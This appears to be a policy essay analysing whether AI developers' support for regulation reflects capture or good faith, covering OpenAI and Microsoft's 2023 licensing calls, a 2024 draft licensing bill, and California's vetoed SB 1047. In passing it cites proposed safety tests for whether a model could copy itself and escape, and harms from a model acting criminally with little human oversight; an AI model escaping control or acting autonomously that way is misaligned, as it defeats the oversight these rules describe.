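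More recent studies also find more evidence of companies resisting rules than of companies seeking costly ones. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) catalogued 249 instances of what they consider capture, most often efforts to shape public narratives or get around existing law. The claim that regulation stifles innovation was among the most common justifications. They call the situation an emergency, but a count of attempts to influence policy can't show how much policy changed as a result.

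*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* tests for information capture using 2,664 public comments on 40 federal requests about AI. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. The study found little support for the idea that public comments alone let companies control what regulators know. But public comments are the most visible form of lobbying, and legislators heard many of the arguments over the state bills in private meetings.

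The AI industry has the features that make regulatory capture likely, which *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) lists as rapid innovation, concentrated resources and regulators who know less than the companies they oversee. But Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, warn that scholars have often mistaken a plausible story for proof. Their example is an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek the abolition of the federal railway commission, because its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and would satisfy the public. The letter shows only what one lawyer with a stake in the outcome expected, but writers have quoted it ever since as evidence that the railways had captured the commission.

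### What compliance costs

Compliance costs should help to distinguish the entry-barrier explanation from the forestalling one, but nobody seems to have published a careful estimate for SB 53. The nearest figures are for a reporting rule for AI developers proposed by the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, published by the free-market think tank AEI, compares the official estimate of 333 hours of work in the first year with estimates from three chatbots of 280 hours (ChatGPT), 380 hours (Grok) and 1,140 hours (Claude). The chatbots' figures are guesses, and none of the four numbers measures what a company actually spent.

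Still, they give a rough idea of the cost. At an assumed $200 an hour, the official figure comes to about $67,000 and the highest chatbot figure to $228,000. For a company just large enough to face SB 53's heavier duties, even the higher sum is less than 0.05% of revenue, and ten times as much work would cost less than 0.5%.

These sums leave out the cost of testing models and protecting them from theft. Large developers already do much of this work, though ZwillGen expects that some will have to overhaul their policies to comply with SB 53. A careless developer might have to spend far more. For a company that already had a framework, the law costs so little that it looks much more like a way to prevent a more burdensome one, or like the modest first step Anthropic described, than like a barrier to competitors.

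### What to look for

The table compares the four self-interested explanations with the good-faith one, which is that the company believes the argument for starting with disclosure. Each entry describes what a company would do if it acted on one motive alone.

| Evidence | Entry barriers | Forestalling | Protection from lawsuits | Reputation | Good faith |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size threshold | Low enough to burden smaller rivals | Little preference, if the law looks serious | Low enough that the company gets the defence | High, to avoid seeming to bully start-ups | Set by risk, with relief for firms that pose little |
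| Liability | Accepts it if rivals would suffer more | Opposes new liability | Wants compliance to be a defence | Avoids opposing it openly | Leaves existing remedies alone; no shield for a weak framework |
| Preemption | Wants a costly national rule | Wants a ceiling at the mild level | Wants a ceiling that also blocks state lawsuits | Takes the popular side | Accepts a ceiling only with strong federal rules |
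| Audits | Favours expensive ones for everyone | Resists them, or wants checks against its own standards | Favours them if passing is a defence | Favours them once they are popular | Favours them as testing methods improve |
| Conduct after the law passes | Seeks wider coverage and strict enforcement | Does the minimum and resists amendments | Cites compliance in court | Advertises compliance and plays down failures | Reports bad results and helps to tighten the rules |
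| Response to growing evidence of risk | Little change | Moves when a stricter law becomes likely | Asks for more protection | Moves with public opinion | Supports stricter rules even without pressure |

A high size threshold is evidence against a plan to burden small rivals, but it doesn't distinguish between forestalling, reputation and good faith, which are all compatible with it. Legislators may also have chosen the threshold themselves. Stigler noticed that politics tends to favour small firms. For example, the smallest American oil refiners received import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest received only 3.8%. A company's own proposals are therefore better evidence of its motives than the law that passed. In July 2025, Anthropic suggested a revenue cut-off a fifth of SB 53's figure, which would have covered some mid-sized companies but still exempted most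 start-ups.

Opposition to new liability is also consistent with both forestalling and good faith, since a company that thinks nobody can yet define a safe model has an honest reason to fear a court's attempt to define one. A company's reaction to a liability shield is better evidence, because a company that only wants time for the science to mature does not need a law that protects it from liability when its models cause harm.

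Support for preemption is ambiguous for a different reason. *Home state effect* argues that state laws can change what firms want from Washington. Vormedal and Meckling give the example of German carmakers, who lobbied for Europe-wide emissions rules in the 1980s after Germany had imposed its own. A developer already bound by California's law might want a national version so that its competitors face the same costs, or so that it doesn't have to comply with several different laws. We can infer more about its motive from how strong a federal rule it would accept in exchange for preemption than from its support for preemption alone.

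A company's conduct after a law passes can also be misread. Carpenter and Moss discuss American textile firms that stopped seeking changes to cotton dust limits once they complied. One economist inferred that the firms now valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers, but Carpenter and Moss point out that inertia or public support could explain the rule's survival just as well. A developer that does not seek changes to SB 53 might be protecting a barrier or might just have other priorities.

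Reputation and good faith are the hardest motives to separate, especially at a company that sells itself as safe. Saanya Ojha argues in *Dario's Treebeard Problem* that Amodei deserves some credit for consistency, because he asked for regulation when OpenAI was clearly ahead and kept asking after Anthropic took the lead. This is evidence against the idea that Anthropic became concerned about the dangers of AI only once it had a market position to defend. It is weaker evidence against the reputational explanation, because a company with a safety brand had reason to be consistent all along. The motives can also coexist. For example, a company's researchers and sales staff may support the same bill for different reasons.

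The best chance to tell whether a company supported a mild law in good faith or only to forestall a harsher one comes when models become more dangerous but the political threat of regulation recedes. Evidence of risk and the threat of regulation usually grow together, and while they do, a company with either motive has reason to accept stricter rules. If the threat receded, a company that only wanted to avoid the harsher law could drop its support for the mild one, whereas a company that believed its own argument would have more reason to press for further regulation.

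## The 2023 calls for licensing by OpenAI and Microsoft

The charge of regulatory capture took hold in 2023, when OpenAI and Microsoft called for licensing, a much stricter policy than a transparency law. On 16 May, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee that the government should license the most capable AI models. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming before the Senate to plead for regulation. Microsoft endorsed licensing on 25 May.

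### What the two companies proposed

Altman was most specific when Senator John Kennedy asked the witnesses which rules they would make. According to *Transcript* (Hendrix, 2023), he wanted a new agency to license "any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and to be able to revoke those licences. A model would have to pass set safety tests, such as one for whether it could copy itself and escape, before its developer could deploy it. Independent experts would audit the results. In his opening statement, Altman had suggested licensing the development of such models as well as their release.

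He gave no figure for the threshold. He told Senator Jon Ossoff that a limit on training compute would be the easiest to write, though it would have to change as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the threshold by what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for when models approached artificial general intelligence, meaning systems about as capable as people across most intellectual work, and not for what models could do at the time. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would apparently not have needed a licence.

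*Governing AI*, by Microsoft's president (Smith, 2023), described licensing in more detail. A new regulator would license the training and deployment of "highly capable" models, probably starting with a compute threshold and later replacing it with one based on capabilities. Developers would notify the regulator before a large training run, assess the model for dangerous capabilities, have internal and external experts test it before release, and keep monitoring it afterwards. Data centres that hosted such models would need their own licences, with conditions on security and possibly on export controls.

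The data centre licences would have applied to Microsoft, which had built the supercomputer in Iowa that OpenAI used to develop GPT-4. They might also have brought Microsoft business, because every developer of a powerful model would have had to rent from a licensed operator or get a licence itself. Smith expected developers to have several vendors to choose from and said they could build their own facilities. But a company that already ran secure data centres around the world would have qualified more easily than a newcomer.

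Other large companies did not join the call. IBM's witness at the Senate hearing, Christina Montgomery, opposed a new agency and wanted rules for particular uses of AI, though she conceded that some tools might need a licence. Google had just published a white paper urging governments to have existing regulators update their rules. The two companies that supported licensing in 2023 had close commercial ties, since Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

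Senator Josh Hawley also raised liability at the hearing. He said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they regulate, and asked why Congress shouldn't just let people sue. He proposed a federal right to sue for anyone harmed by generative AI. Altman replied that he thought people could already sue, and that clearer laws would be good. He did not claim the protection of Section 230, the law that shields online platforms from liability for what their users post. These answers committed OpenAI to very little, but Altman was not asking for immunity in exchange for a licence.

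### The charge that licences would shut out competitors

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman, wanted a safety review like the one the Food and Drug Administration applies to drugs. But he warned that badly designed rules could burden small companies so heavily that only large ones could comply, without improving safety. Altman had just raised a similar concern, saying that the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies, and that it should not slow down start-ups or open-source projects.

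Others thought the calls for licensing were meant to burden small companies. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen, of Andreessen Horowitz, published *Why AI Will Save the World*, which used Yandle's idea of bootleggers and Baptists to cast AI executives as bootleggers who hoped for a government-protected cartel, safe from start-ups and open source. That October Andrew Ng, who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large companies were stoking fear of human extinction because they would rather not compete with open source. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind of trying to capture regulation of the industry. All three critics had interests of their own, since Andreessen and Ng invested in start-ups and LeCun's employer released its models for anyone to download.

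The companies answered that only a handful of very advanced models would need licences. Smith wrote that the aim was to leave the existing "rich ecosystem" of models alone. This was a reasonable answer for most start-ups in 2023, but it depended on regulators keeping the threshold up to date. For example, if a compute threshold initially caught training runs that cost $100 million and the price of computing halved every two years, the same threshold would catch a $25 million run after four years and a $12.5 million run after six.

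The answer was weaker for open models. A company that publishes a model for download cannot monitor how people use it or keep it inside licensed data centres. Microsoft's conditions could therefore have ruled out open release of any highly capable model, even by a company as large as Meta. That would have removed a source of competition for OpenAI and Microsoft, though it might also have been good policy if the model was dangerous.

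### What OpenAI had sought in Europe

A month after the hearing, TIME published documents showing that OpenAI had been lobbying for lighter rules in Europe. Three OpenAI employees met European Commission officials in June 2022, according to *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023). They worried that the draft AI Act would class general-purpose systems as "high risk", a status that carried duties on transparency, traceability and human oversight.

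OpenAI set out its objections in a seven-page white paper that September. It argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, even though customers might put it to high-risk uses. OpenAI wanted to scrap a proposed amendment that would have classed systems as high-risk if people could mistake their output for human work. It also asked for exemptions for tasks such as drafting job descriptions, and for freedom to update its systems for safety reasons without a long official assessment first.

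The European Parliament's text of June 2023 left out the disputed amendment and gave powerful general-purpose models a shorter list of duties, including risk assessments. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of the campaign group European Digital Rights. The documents don't establish how much OpenAI influenced this outcome, because Google and Microsoft had lobbied for similar changes.

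The white paper came eight months before Altman's Senate testimony, so it does not show OpenAI asking for licences in Washington while opposing them in Brussels. OpenAI told TIME that the Act had since changed a great deal and that the company had spoken publicly about the technology's advancing capabilities. A company could also believe, without contradiction, that GPT-3 was fairly harmless and that a far stronger model would need a licence. But both positions spared the products OpenAI was selling at the time. In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the Act, though he soon withdrew the remark.

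Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety measures but refused to accept them as a legal minimum. If he is right, the lobbying looks more like an attempt to avoid costs than to impose them on rivals.

### What an approval regime would have contained

Neither company's 2023 proposal was a draft law. In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group in Washington, published a draft law as a model for Congress. Zvi Mowshowitz went through it clause by clause in *RTFB*.

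The bill would have created a Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Administration and sorted AI systems into four tiers. Systems trained with fewer than 10^24 operations would at first have faced no restrictions. Above that threshold, a developer would have had to register its training plan in advance and test the model every month. If the model scored 80% on any specified benchmark, the developer would have had to stop training and report the result.

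High-concern systems would have needed four separate permits:

- one for the hardware;
- one to train the model;
- one to possess its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- one to deploy it to a particular set of users.

A developer that added features it had not planned would have needed a new training permit, and one that substantially changed its user base would have needed a new deployment permit. A form of less than two pages would have covered specialised tools such as weather forecasting and fraud detection.

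The first threshold was a hundred times lower than the one California later adopted in SB 53. Nine days after the bill appeared, Meta released a 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At an estimated six operations per parameter per token, its training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations, about six times the threshold. Registration and monthly tests are much less demanding than a permit, but they would have applied to far more models than the handful Altman and Smith had described.

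Officials would have scored each application on its safety plan and on the applicant's resources, reputation and record of forecasting what its models could do. To deploy a model, a developer would have needed to show evidence that the model was "robustly aligned", meaning that it would reliably behave as intended. There was no agreed test for this, so the agency would have had to rely heavily on judgement.

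Will Duffield of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, called the bill an "abjectly unconstitutional system of prior restraint". Prior restraint means blocking speech before it is made, which American courts rarely allow. The objection holds only if courts would treat an AI model as speech. Mowshowitz dismissed the comment as the sort of thing Cato says about every bill. He sympathised with the bill's aims but had serious doubts about the scoring. He worried that a company might spend heavily on a model without knowing what score would earn it a permit, and that officials might favour insiders, keep out newcomers or punish a company they disliked. He named Elon Musk as someone who might be refused a permit.

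He saw no easy way around this. If the agency must grant a permit to everyone who meets fixed technical rules, a determined company will find ways to satisfy the rules while ignoring their purpose. But if officials may use their judgement, companies gain by influencing them. The drafters tried to limit that influence by barring anyone who had worked at a frontier lab in the previous three years from senior posts, and by banning senior staff from lobbying for three years after they left. A good argument for starting with disclosure is that a transparency law leaves officials far fewer decisions to make, so a company has less to gain by capturing them.

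### Altman's reversal in 2025

Altman returned to the Senate on 8 May 2025, this time before the Commerce Committee. According to a machine transcript from Coconote, he was asked how harmful it would be to follow the European Union and create "a heavy-handed prior approval government regulatory process". He replied, "I think that would be disastrous." Fortune (2025) reported that he asked instead for "sensible regulation" that "does not slow us down".

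Microsoft's position had shifted too. Smith testified alongside Altman and the heads of two AI computing suppliers, and Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, describes all four as urging a hands-off approach. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, later said that every witness had agreed heavy-handed regulation would be disastrous, according to Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*. Cruz's summary doesn't establish that Smith rejected every form of licensing.

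The question was loaded, because few people would defend a "heavy-handed" process and the EU's AI Act does not require official approval before the release of a general-purpose model. But Altman could still have supported a narrow licence for the strongest models. In 2023 he had wanted a form of prior approval, in which models would have to pass tests before deployment under an agency that could withdraw a developer's licence.

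It is more plausible that Altman had lost faith in licensing as a remedy than that he had become less worried about the risks. The evidence of risk was growing. Only the month before, OpenAI had released o3, which outscored expert virologists, and help with biological agents was one of the two thresholds he had suggested to Ossoff. The tests that licensing would rely on were still poor, as Anthropic would soon argue.

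Competition with China is a better explanation. Altman had already told Senator Peter Welch in 2023 that an agency might slow American industry enough for China to move ahead. By 2025 DeepSeek had shown how close Chinese developers were, so someone who had always weighed safety against the American lead could sincerely have changed his mind. The argument also suited the hearing, which was called "Winning the AI Race" and at which PBS quotes Cruz as saying that China aimed to lead the world in AI by 2030.

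The political change was even larger. In 2023 senators of both parties, including Durbin, Lindsey Graham, Welch and Cory Booker, supported a new agency, according to the law firm Pillsbury. Two years later Cruz considered even testing regimes unnecessary or harmful, according to IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, and he called guidance documents "something out of Orwell". In *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, Mowshowitz guessed that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the mood. His guess best explains the timing, and it also explains why Microsoft moved at the same time.

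Some critics suspect that the companies never expected Congress to pass a licensing law, so asking for one carried almost no risk and made them look responsible. The missing threshold and the exemption for existing models are consistent with that suspicion. But OpenAI repeated the idea in written comments to a Commerce Department agency, suggesting that future high-risk models might need registration and licensing, as Search Engine Journal reported. Microsoft also discussed licensing its own data centres in more detail than it needed to if the proposal was only for show. In September 2023 Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal, who had chaired the May hearing, proposed a framework that included licensing. Smith wrote in Microsoft's *Developing and deploying AI responsibly* that the framework included many of the principles the company favoured. These public statements don't show what either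 company told legislators in private.

The reversal also counts against the original charge of regulatory capture. Cheap Chinese models and free downloadable ones had made a barrier to entry more valuable to OpenAI by 2025 than it was in 2023, yet Altman spoke against one. A defender of the charge could reply that a barrier was no longer available. Altman's opposition to checks before release did not last either, and by September 2026 OpenAI was asking Congress to require evaluations before deployment.

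## California's SB 1047, vetoed in 2024

Congress never wrote the licensing law that Altman and Smith had described, but in 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have held frontier developers to a legal standard of care. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill, SB 1047, that February. Its sponsors were Encode Justice, Economic Security California Action and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group concerned with catastrophic risk. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic sought substantial amendments. Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

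### The bill as introduced

The February version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), required developers to decide before training a model whether they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability". They had to allow for a margin of safety and for later changes to the model. A hazardous capability was one that made certain disasters much easier to cause, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure.

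A developer that could rule this out certified so under penalty of perjury and was exempt from most of the other duties. Otherwise, it had to protect the model from theft, be able to shut it down and write a safety protocol, and it could not begin training while an unreasonable risk remained.

The February version of the bill covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any model likely to perform as well as one trained on that scale in 2024, whatever they cost to train. Because training methods keep improving, a start-up might have matched that performance a few years later for far less money. Critics who said the bill threatened small companies therefore had a point at this stage.

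By June the bill covered only models that used more than $100 million of computing, and legislators were removing the exemption for models that developers certified as safe. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) called the remaining duties "not onerous" because they broadly matched what developers already claimed to do. As the committee noted, the bill did not create a licensing regime, since no official had to approve a model. But it barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and the attorney general could challenge a developer's judgement of that risk in court.

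### What the legislature changed in August

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), imposed duties on developers at several stages. Before training, a developer had to secure the model, build the shutdown capability and write a safety protocol specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer was following it. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause a critical harm, keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards. After release, it had to undergo yearly audits and report safety incidents.

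The bill's term "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from criminal conduct by a model acting with little human oversight. The definition included other harms of similar severity but excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere.

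The table compares this text with the California Legislature's version of 3 July, the last before the August amendments.

| Provision | 3 July | As passed |
|---|---|---|
| Covered models | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million of computing | Unchanged |
| Fine-tuning that makes someone a new developer | At least 3 × 10^25 operations | Same, and more than $10 million of computing |
| Standard of care | "Reasonable assurance" that the developer will not produce an unreasonably risky model | "Reasonable care" to avoid producing one |
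| Safety protocol | Full copy to a state agency | Redacted copy to the public; attorney general may see the rest |
| Shutdown capability | Required | Required, but only for models the developer controls |
| Critical harm | Harm a model "caused or enabled" | Harm it "caused or materially enabled"; same damage threshold |
| Audits | Yearly from 2028, with non-binding guidance | Yearly from 2026, with binding state rules to follow |
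| Fines | For any violation from 2026 | Only for violations that cause harm or an imminent risk |
| Court orders | Only after harm or an imminent risk; could include deleting the model | Available for any violation; no mention of deletion |
| Compliance statements | Under penalty of perjury | Signed, with no new crime |
| State agency | New Frontier Model Division, under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency takes over, under a nine-member board |
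| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Removed |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Unchanged |

The amendments mostly weakened the bill, but they also brought the audits forward by two years and let the public read the protocols. The change from "assurance" to "care" meant that a developer would have been judged on how it had behaved rather than on the result it had promised. Courts have long experience of judging whether someone took reasonable care.

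The August changes stopped the attorney general from seeking fines before any harm or imminent risk, which Tech Policy Press describes as a narrowing, but they also let the attorney general seek court orders at that stage. Suppose that in 2027 a developer released a $100 million model without testing it, and no harm had occurred yet. Under the July text, the state could have sought a fine of up to $10 million but could not have obtained an order to stop unless the danger was imminent. Under the final text, it could not have sought the fine, but it could have asked a judge to order the developer to test the model or withdraw it.

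California law requires a threat of irreparable injury for such orders, according to Nathan Calvin's *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, written for one of the bill's sponsors. But an order could cost the developer more than a fine. If the model earned $5 million a day, a month off the market would cost $150 million.

### A cyberattack under the bill and under ordinary law

Suppose criminals use a model trained with $200 million of computing to get precise instructions for attacking a Californian power company. The attack causes $800 million of damage but kills nobody.

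This would be a critical harm under the bill, unless an ordinary person could have found the same instructions elsewhere. The developer would have to report the incident within 72 hours of learning of it. It would owe money only if it had broken one of its duties, most likely the duty to take reasonable care. A court would consider several factors, none decisive alone: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether it had followed the protocol, how the protocol compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously it had investigated the risks.

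Only a careless developer would be liable under the bill. It could be fined up to $20 million (10% of its computing cost), or $60 million for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also seek damages, including punitive damages, though the bill did not specify whose losses these would cover. The developer could not use its terms of service to pass the liability on to its customers.

The $500 million threshold mattered less for fines than it seemed from the public debate. The bill used it to define the disasters a developer had to guard against, but a fine required only that a violation had harmed a person or property. If a developer had skipped its tests and an attack using its model had done $300 million of damage, the attorney general could still have sought a fine.

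Without SB 1047, the power company could still sue for negligence. The Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) pointed to section 1714(a) of California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. The company would have to prove that the developer owed it a duty, was careless, and caused its losses by being careless. Duty would be the hardest to prove, because the developer had no contract with the company and a criminal carried out the attack. Shops that lost trade in the blackout would have a weaker case, since courts often refuse compensation for purely financial losses. But if the power company won, it could recover its full losses, which could be far more than the bill's fine.

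The $20 million fine is 2.5% of the damage in this example. The bill would have affected liability more by making the duty of care explicit, letting the state enforce it, and requiring records that could show whether a developer had met it. It would have left existing rights to sue intact.

### Anthropic's requests and how many it got

On 23 July Anthropic (2024) wrote to Buffy Wicks, who chaired the Assembly Appropriations Committee, offering to support the bill if legislators amended it. The company wanted to keep what it called the "safety core", under which developers would publish a safety protocol, be honest about it, and have an incentive to make it work. The state would not decide what went into the protocol. If a poor protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability, even if someone else had misused the model.

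Anthropic argued that the state would probably get detailed rules wrong, since even its own Responsible Scaling Policy had proved ambiguous when the company first applied it to a product launch. The letter contained fifteen main requests:

| Request | Outcome in the final text |
|---|---|
| Limit pre-harm enforcement to missing or unimplemented protocols, false statements and imminent catastrophic risks | Partly adopted: fines narrowed, court orders widened |
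| Make the quality of a protocol a factor in judging reasonable care | Adopted |
| Abolish the Frontier Model Division, leaving an existing agency only the power to raise the threshold | Partly adopted: division abolished, but the agency also got guidance and audit powers |
| Drop uniform pricing | Adopted |
| Drop identity checks on large buyers of cloud computing | Rejected |
| Limit whistleblower protection to false statements and breaches of the protocol | Rejected |
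| Ask for less precise and reproducible testing plans | Partly adopted: test details due before release instead of before training |
| Fix wording that might block outside testing | Adopted |
| Remove criminal penalties and references to perjury | Adopted for perjury |
| Exclude authorised military and intelligence work, and delete the catch-all category of harm | Mostly rejected: catch-all kept, with an exception for conflicts with federal contracts |
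| Publish redacted protocols instead of filing them with a new agency | Adopted, with access for the attorney general |
| Remove whistleblower duties concerning contractors | Partly adopted: contractors could use the developer's own reporting process |
| Count fine-tuning as a new model only above $10 million or 10% of the original cost, whichever is greater | Mostly adopted, without the 10% test |
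| Replace deletion of a model with secure storage | Partly adopted: bill no longer mentioned deletion |
| Allow 15 days to report incidents instead of 72 hours | Rejected, though SB 53 later allowed 15 days |

On 21 August, Anthropic (2024) sent Newsom a second letter, signed by Amodei. He described the amended bill as "halfway" between Anthropic's version and the original, which matches the table. He wrote that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs" but that the company was not certain.

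He said the bill would force every large developer to have a safety protocol and be honest about it, whereas some had no such policy and nothing stopped the others from misdescribing theirs. It would also give developers a reason to write good protocols, by linking them to liability, and push companies to invest in the science of reducing risk. He thought the burden was manageable for a company like Anthropic, and warned that serious misuse of AI might be possible within one to three years.

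Amodei's main remaining worry was that the bill allowed enforcement before any harm had occurred. Auditors would have to check every requirement, including the vague duty of reasonable care, under binding rules that a state agency had yet to write. The attorney general could also seek court orders before harm occurred. He thought a judicious administration could handle both problems but saw room for overreach.

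These letters complicate the idea that frontier developers simply preferred transparency to liability. In 2024 Anthropic asked for a law that made developers easier to hold liable after a catastrophe, in exchange for fewer ways to punish them beforehand. This was a substantial concession, since judgments after a disaster could be enormous. It also suited Anthropic in some ways, because a company with an established safety protocol would benefit if courts compared protocols, and would pay damages only after a catastrophe. Some of the other requests had less to do with safety science. For example, dropping the identity checks would have spared cloud providers, including Anthropic's investors Amazon and Google, some paperwork.

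Amodei also told Newsom that more prescriptive rules might make sense in as little as two or three years, once the industry had settled on best practices. In the meantime, he suggested backing transparency with harder incentives, such as stronger liability, private regulators or insurance rules. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later, it complained of the "prescriptive technical mandates" that had "plagued" the 2024 effort. That complaint fits its objections to the original bill better than its description of the amended one, which it had told Newsom let companies decide the details of their protocols.

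### The opponents and the other supporters

OpenAI wrote to Wiener opposing the bill on the same day as Amodei's letter (OpenAI, 2024). Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because chemical, biological and nuclear risks are matters of national security. He wrote that federal agencies had the expertise and that states would dilute it by competing for the same few specialists. He also argued that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, and that engineers might leave California. Kwon said OpenAI would accept state laws on narrower subjects such as deepfakes and bias in hiring.

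Wiener replied that OpenAI "doesn't criticise a single provision of the bill", according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). This was nearly right, because Kwon objected to state officials enforcing safety protocols but did not call any particular duty unworkable. Kwon's warning about companies leaving was weak, because the bill defined a developer by the model it trained, not by where its offices were. A developer that moved to Texas would probably still have had to comply if it offered its model to Californians.

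The argument for regulating AI at the federal level was more serious, but no federal law was expected soon. OpenAI pointed to an executive order, voluntary commitments and bills it had endorsed, including one to give the US AI Safety Institute formal backing from Congress. None of these would have created the licensing agency Altman had requested fifteen months earlier. Amodei also thought national rules might be better in theory, but he doubted Congress would act in time.

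Meta's objections addressed the bill's text more closely. The European Audiovisual Observatory (2024) quotes a letter in which Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, argued that the bill would make AI less safe, endanger open-source models, fragment regulation and "rely on standards that do not exist". The last complaint resembles Anthropic's argument that the science was immature. The amendments only partly addressed the complaint about open models. If Meta released a covered model and someone spent $50,000 removing its safeguards, Meta would still have owed a duty of reasonable care over the altered version, but the shutdown requirement did not apply to copies outside Meta's control.

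Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would hinder innovation and investment, weaken American leadership and create "unnecessary and arbitrary obstacles" for a competitive industry. By then the $100 million floor exempted most start-ups, though not those that hoped to train the largest models. Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024) attributes opposition from Google, Meta and OpenAI to fear that the bill would hamper innovation.

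Axios counts Elon Musk, like Anthropic, among the bill's cautious supporters. The bill could have applied to his own company, xAI, which was building large models. Former OpenAI employees also wrote in support, arguing that the public should be involved in decisions about high-risk systems and that published protocols would help make this possible. The Assembly committee's June analysis had begun with an open letter from current and former employees of AI companies, who warned that their employers had "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The letter did not endorse SB 1047, but its signatories did not trust the companies to regulate themselves.

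### Newsom's reasons for the veto

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate by 30 to 9 the next day. The Senate had passed a stricter version by 32 to 1 in May, so opposition there grew even as the bill became milder. The legislature can override a veto with two-thirds of each house, or 54 votes in the Assembly. The bill had received six fewer than that, so whether it became law depended on the governor.

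In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly to which models the bill covered. He wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the expensive ones it targeted, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He added that it took no account of whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed basic tasks. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing.

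Newsom accepted only part of the industry's case. He agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and he called for enforceable consequences for bad actors. He also rejected OpenAI's central argument, writing that a California-only approach "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

Newsom's objection that the size threshold left out small models that could also be dangerous is hard to reconcile with a wish to lighten regulation. The obvious remedy would be a broader law, which would have burdened the start-ups that opponents wanted to protect. A year later he signed SB 53, which used the same compute threshold. His concern about evidence is more believable, since he appointed the expert group whose report shaped that law.

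According to TechRepublic's *California Governor Vetoes Proposed AI Safety Bill*, Wiener complained that Newsom, in his veto message, criticised the bill both for not going far enough and for going too far. *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill* (Brice, 2024) describes an "intense lobbying campaign" against the bill. Newsom noted in the message that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not indicate there how much their opposition influenced his decision.

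### The attacks on Anthropic and Amodei's account

Anthropic's attempt at a compromise angered people on both sides. Some people who worried about AI risk thought the company was gutting the bill. One forum comment, *What's the evidence that this document is real / written by Anthropic?*, singled out as "particularly concerning" the sentence in the July letter that proposed replacing pre-harm enforcement with responsibility for actual catastrophes. The concern is reasonable, because liability is a weak deterrent against the largest disasters. A company worth $20 billion cannot pay for $100 billion of damage, so it has too little financial reason to prevent the last $80 billion. Damages also cannot undo deaths. Opponents of regulation attacked Anthropic for helping a bill they considered harmful. Amodei later recalled that one investor had made extreme, mafia-style threats to get the company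 to oppose it outright.

Amodei gave this account in a long post on X in December 2026, while defending Anthropic's policy record. 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Phoenix, carries the full post in translation. He wrote that Anthropic soon concluded Newsom would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral or supportive. He did not count Anthropic, which then had about 500 employees, as large. He recalled that the big companies hated the bill far more than ordinary legislation, so he spent weeks on it, discussed their concerns with them and wrote most of the July letter. He believed Anthropic had almost persuaded them to soften their opposition, but they decided that even the amended text was too strict.

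The outcome fits his prediction. The bill passed both houses comfortably, no large developer came to support it, and Newsom vetoed it. But a single veto can't show that a neutral company would have saved the bill. Newsom also faced pressure from members of Congress. Kwon's letter cited Nancy Pelosi and other Californian members, who had urged Newsom to veto the bill if it passed in its existing form. After the August amendments, House Science Committee Democrats (2024) told the Assembly's speaker that the bill had improved but still had "substantial problems". Newsom had national ambitions, so he would have had reason to listen to them even if OpenAI had stayed silent.

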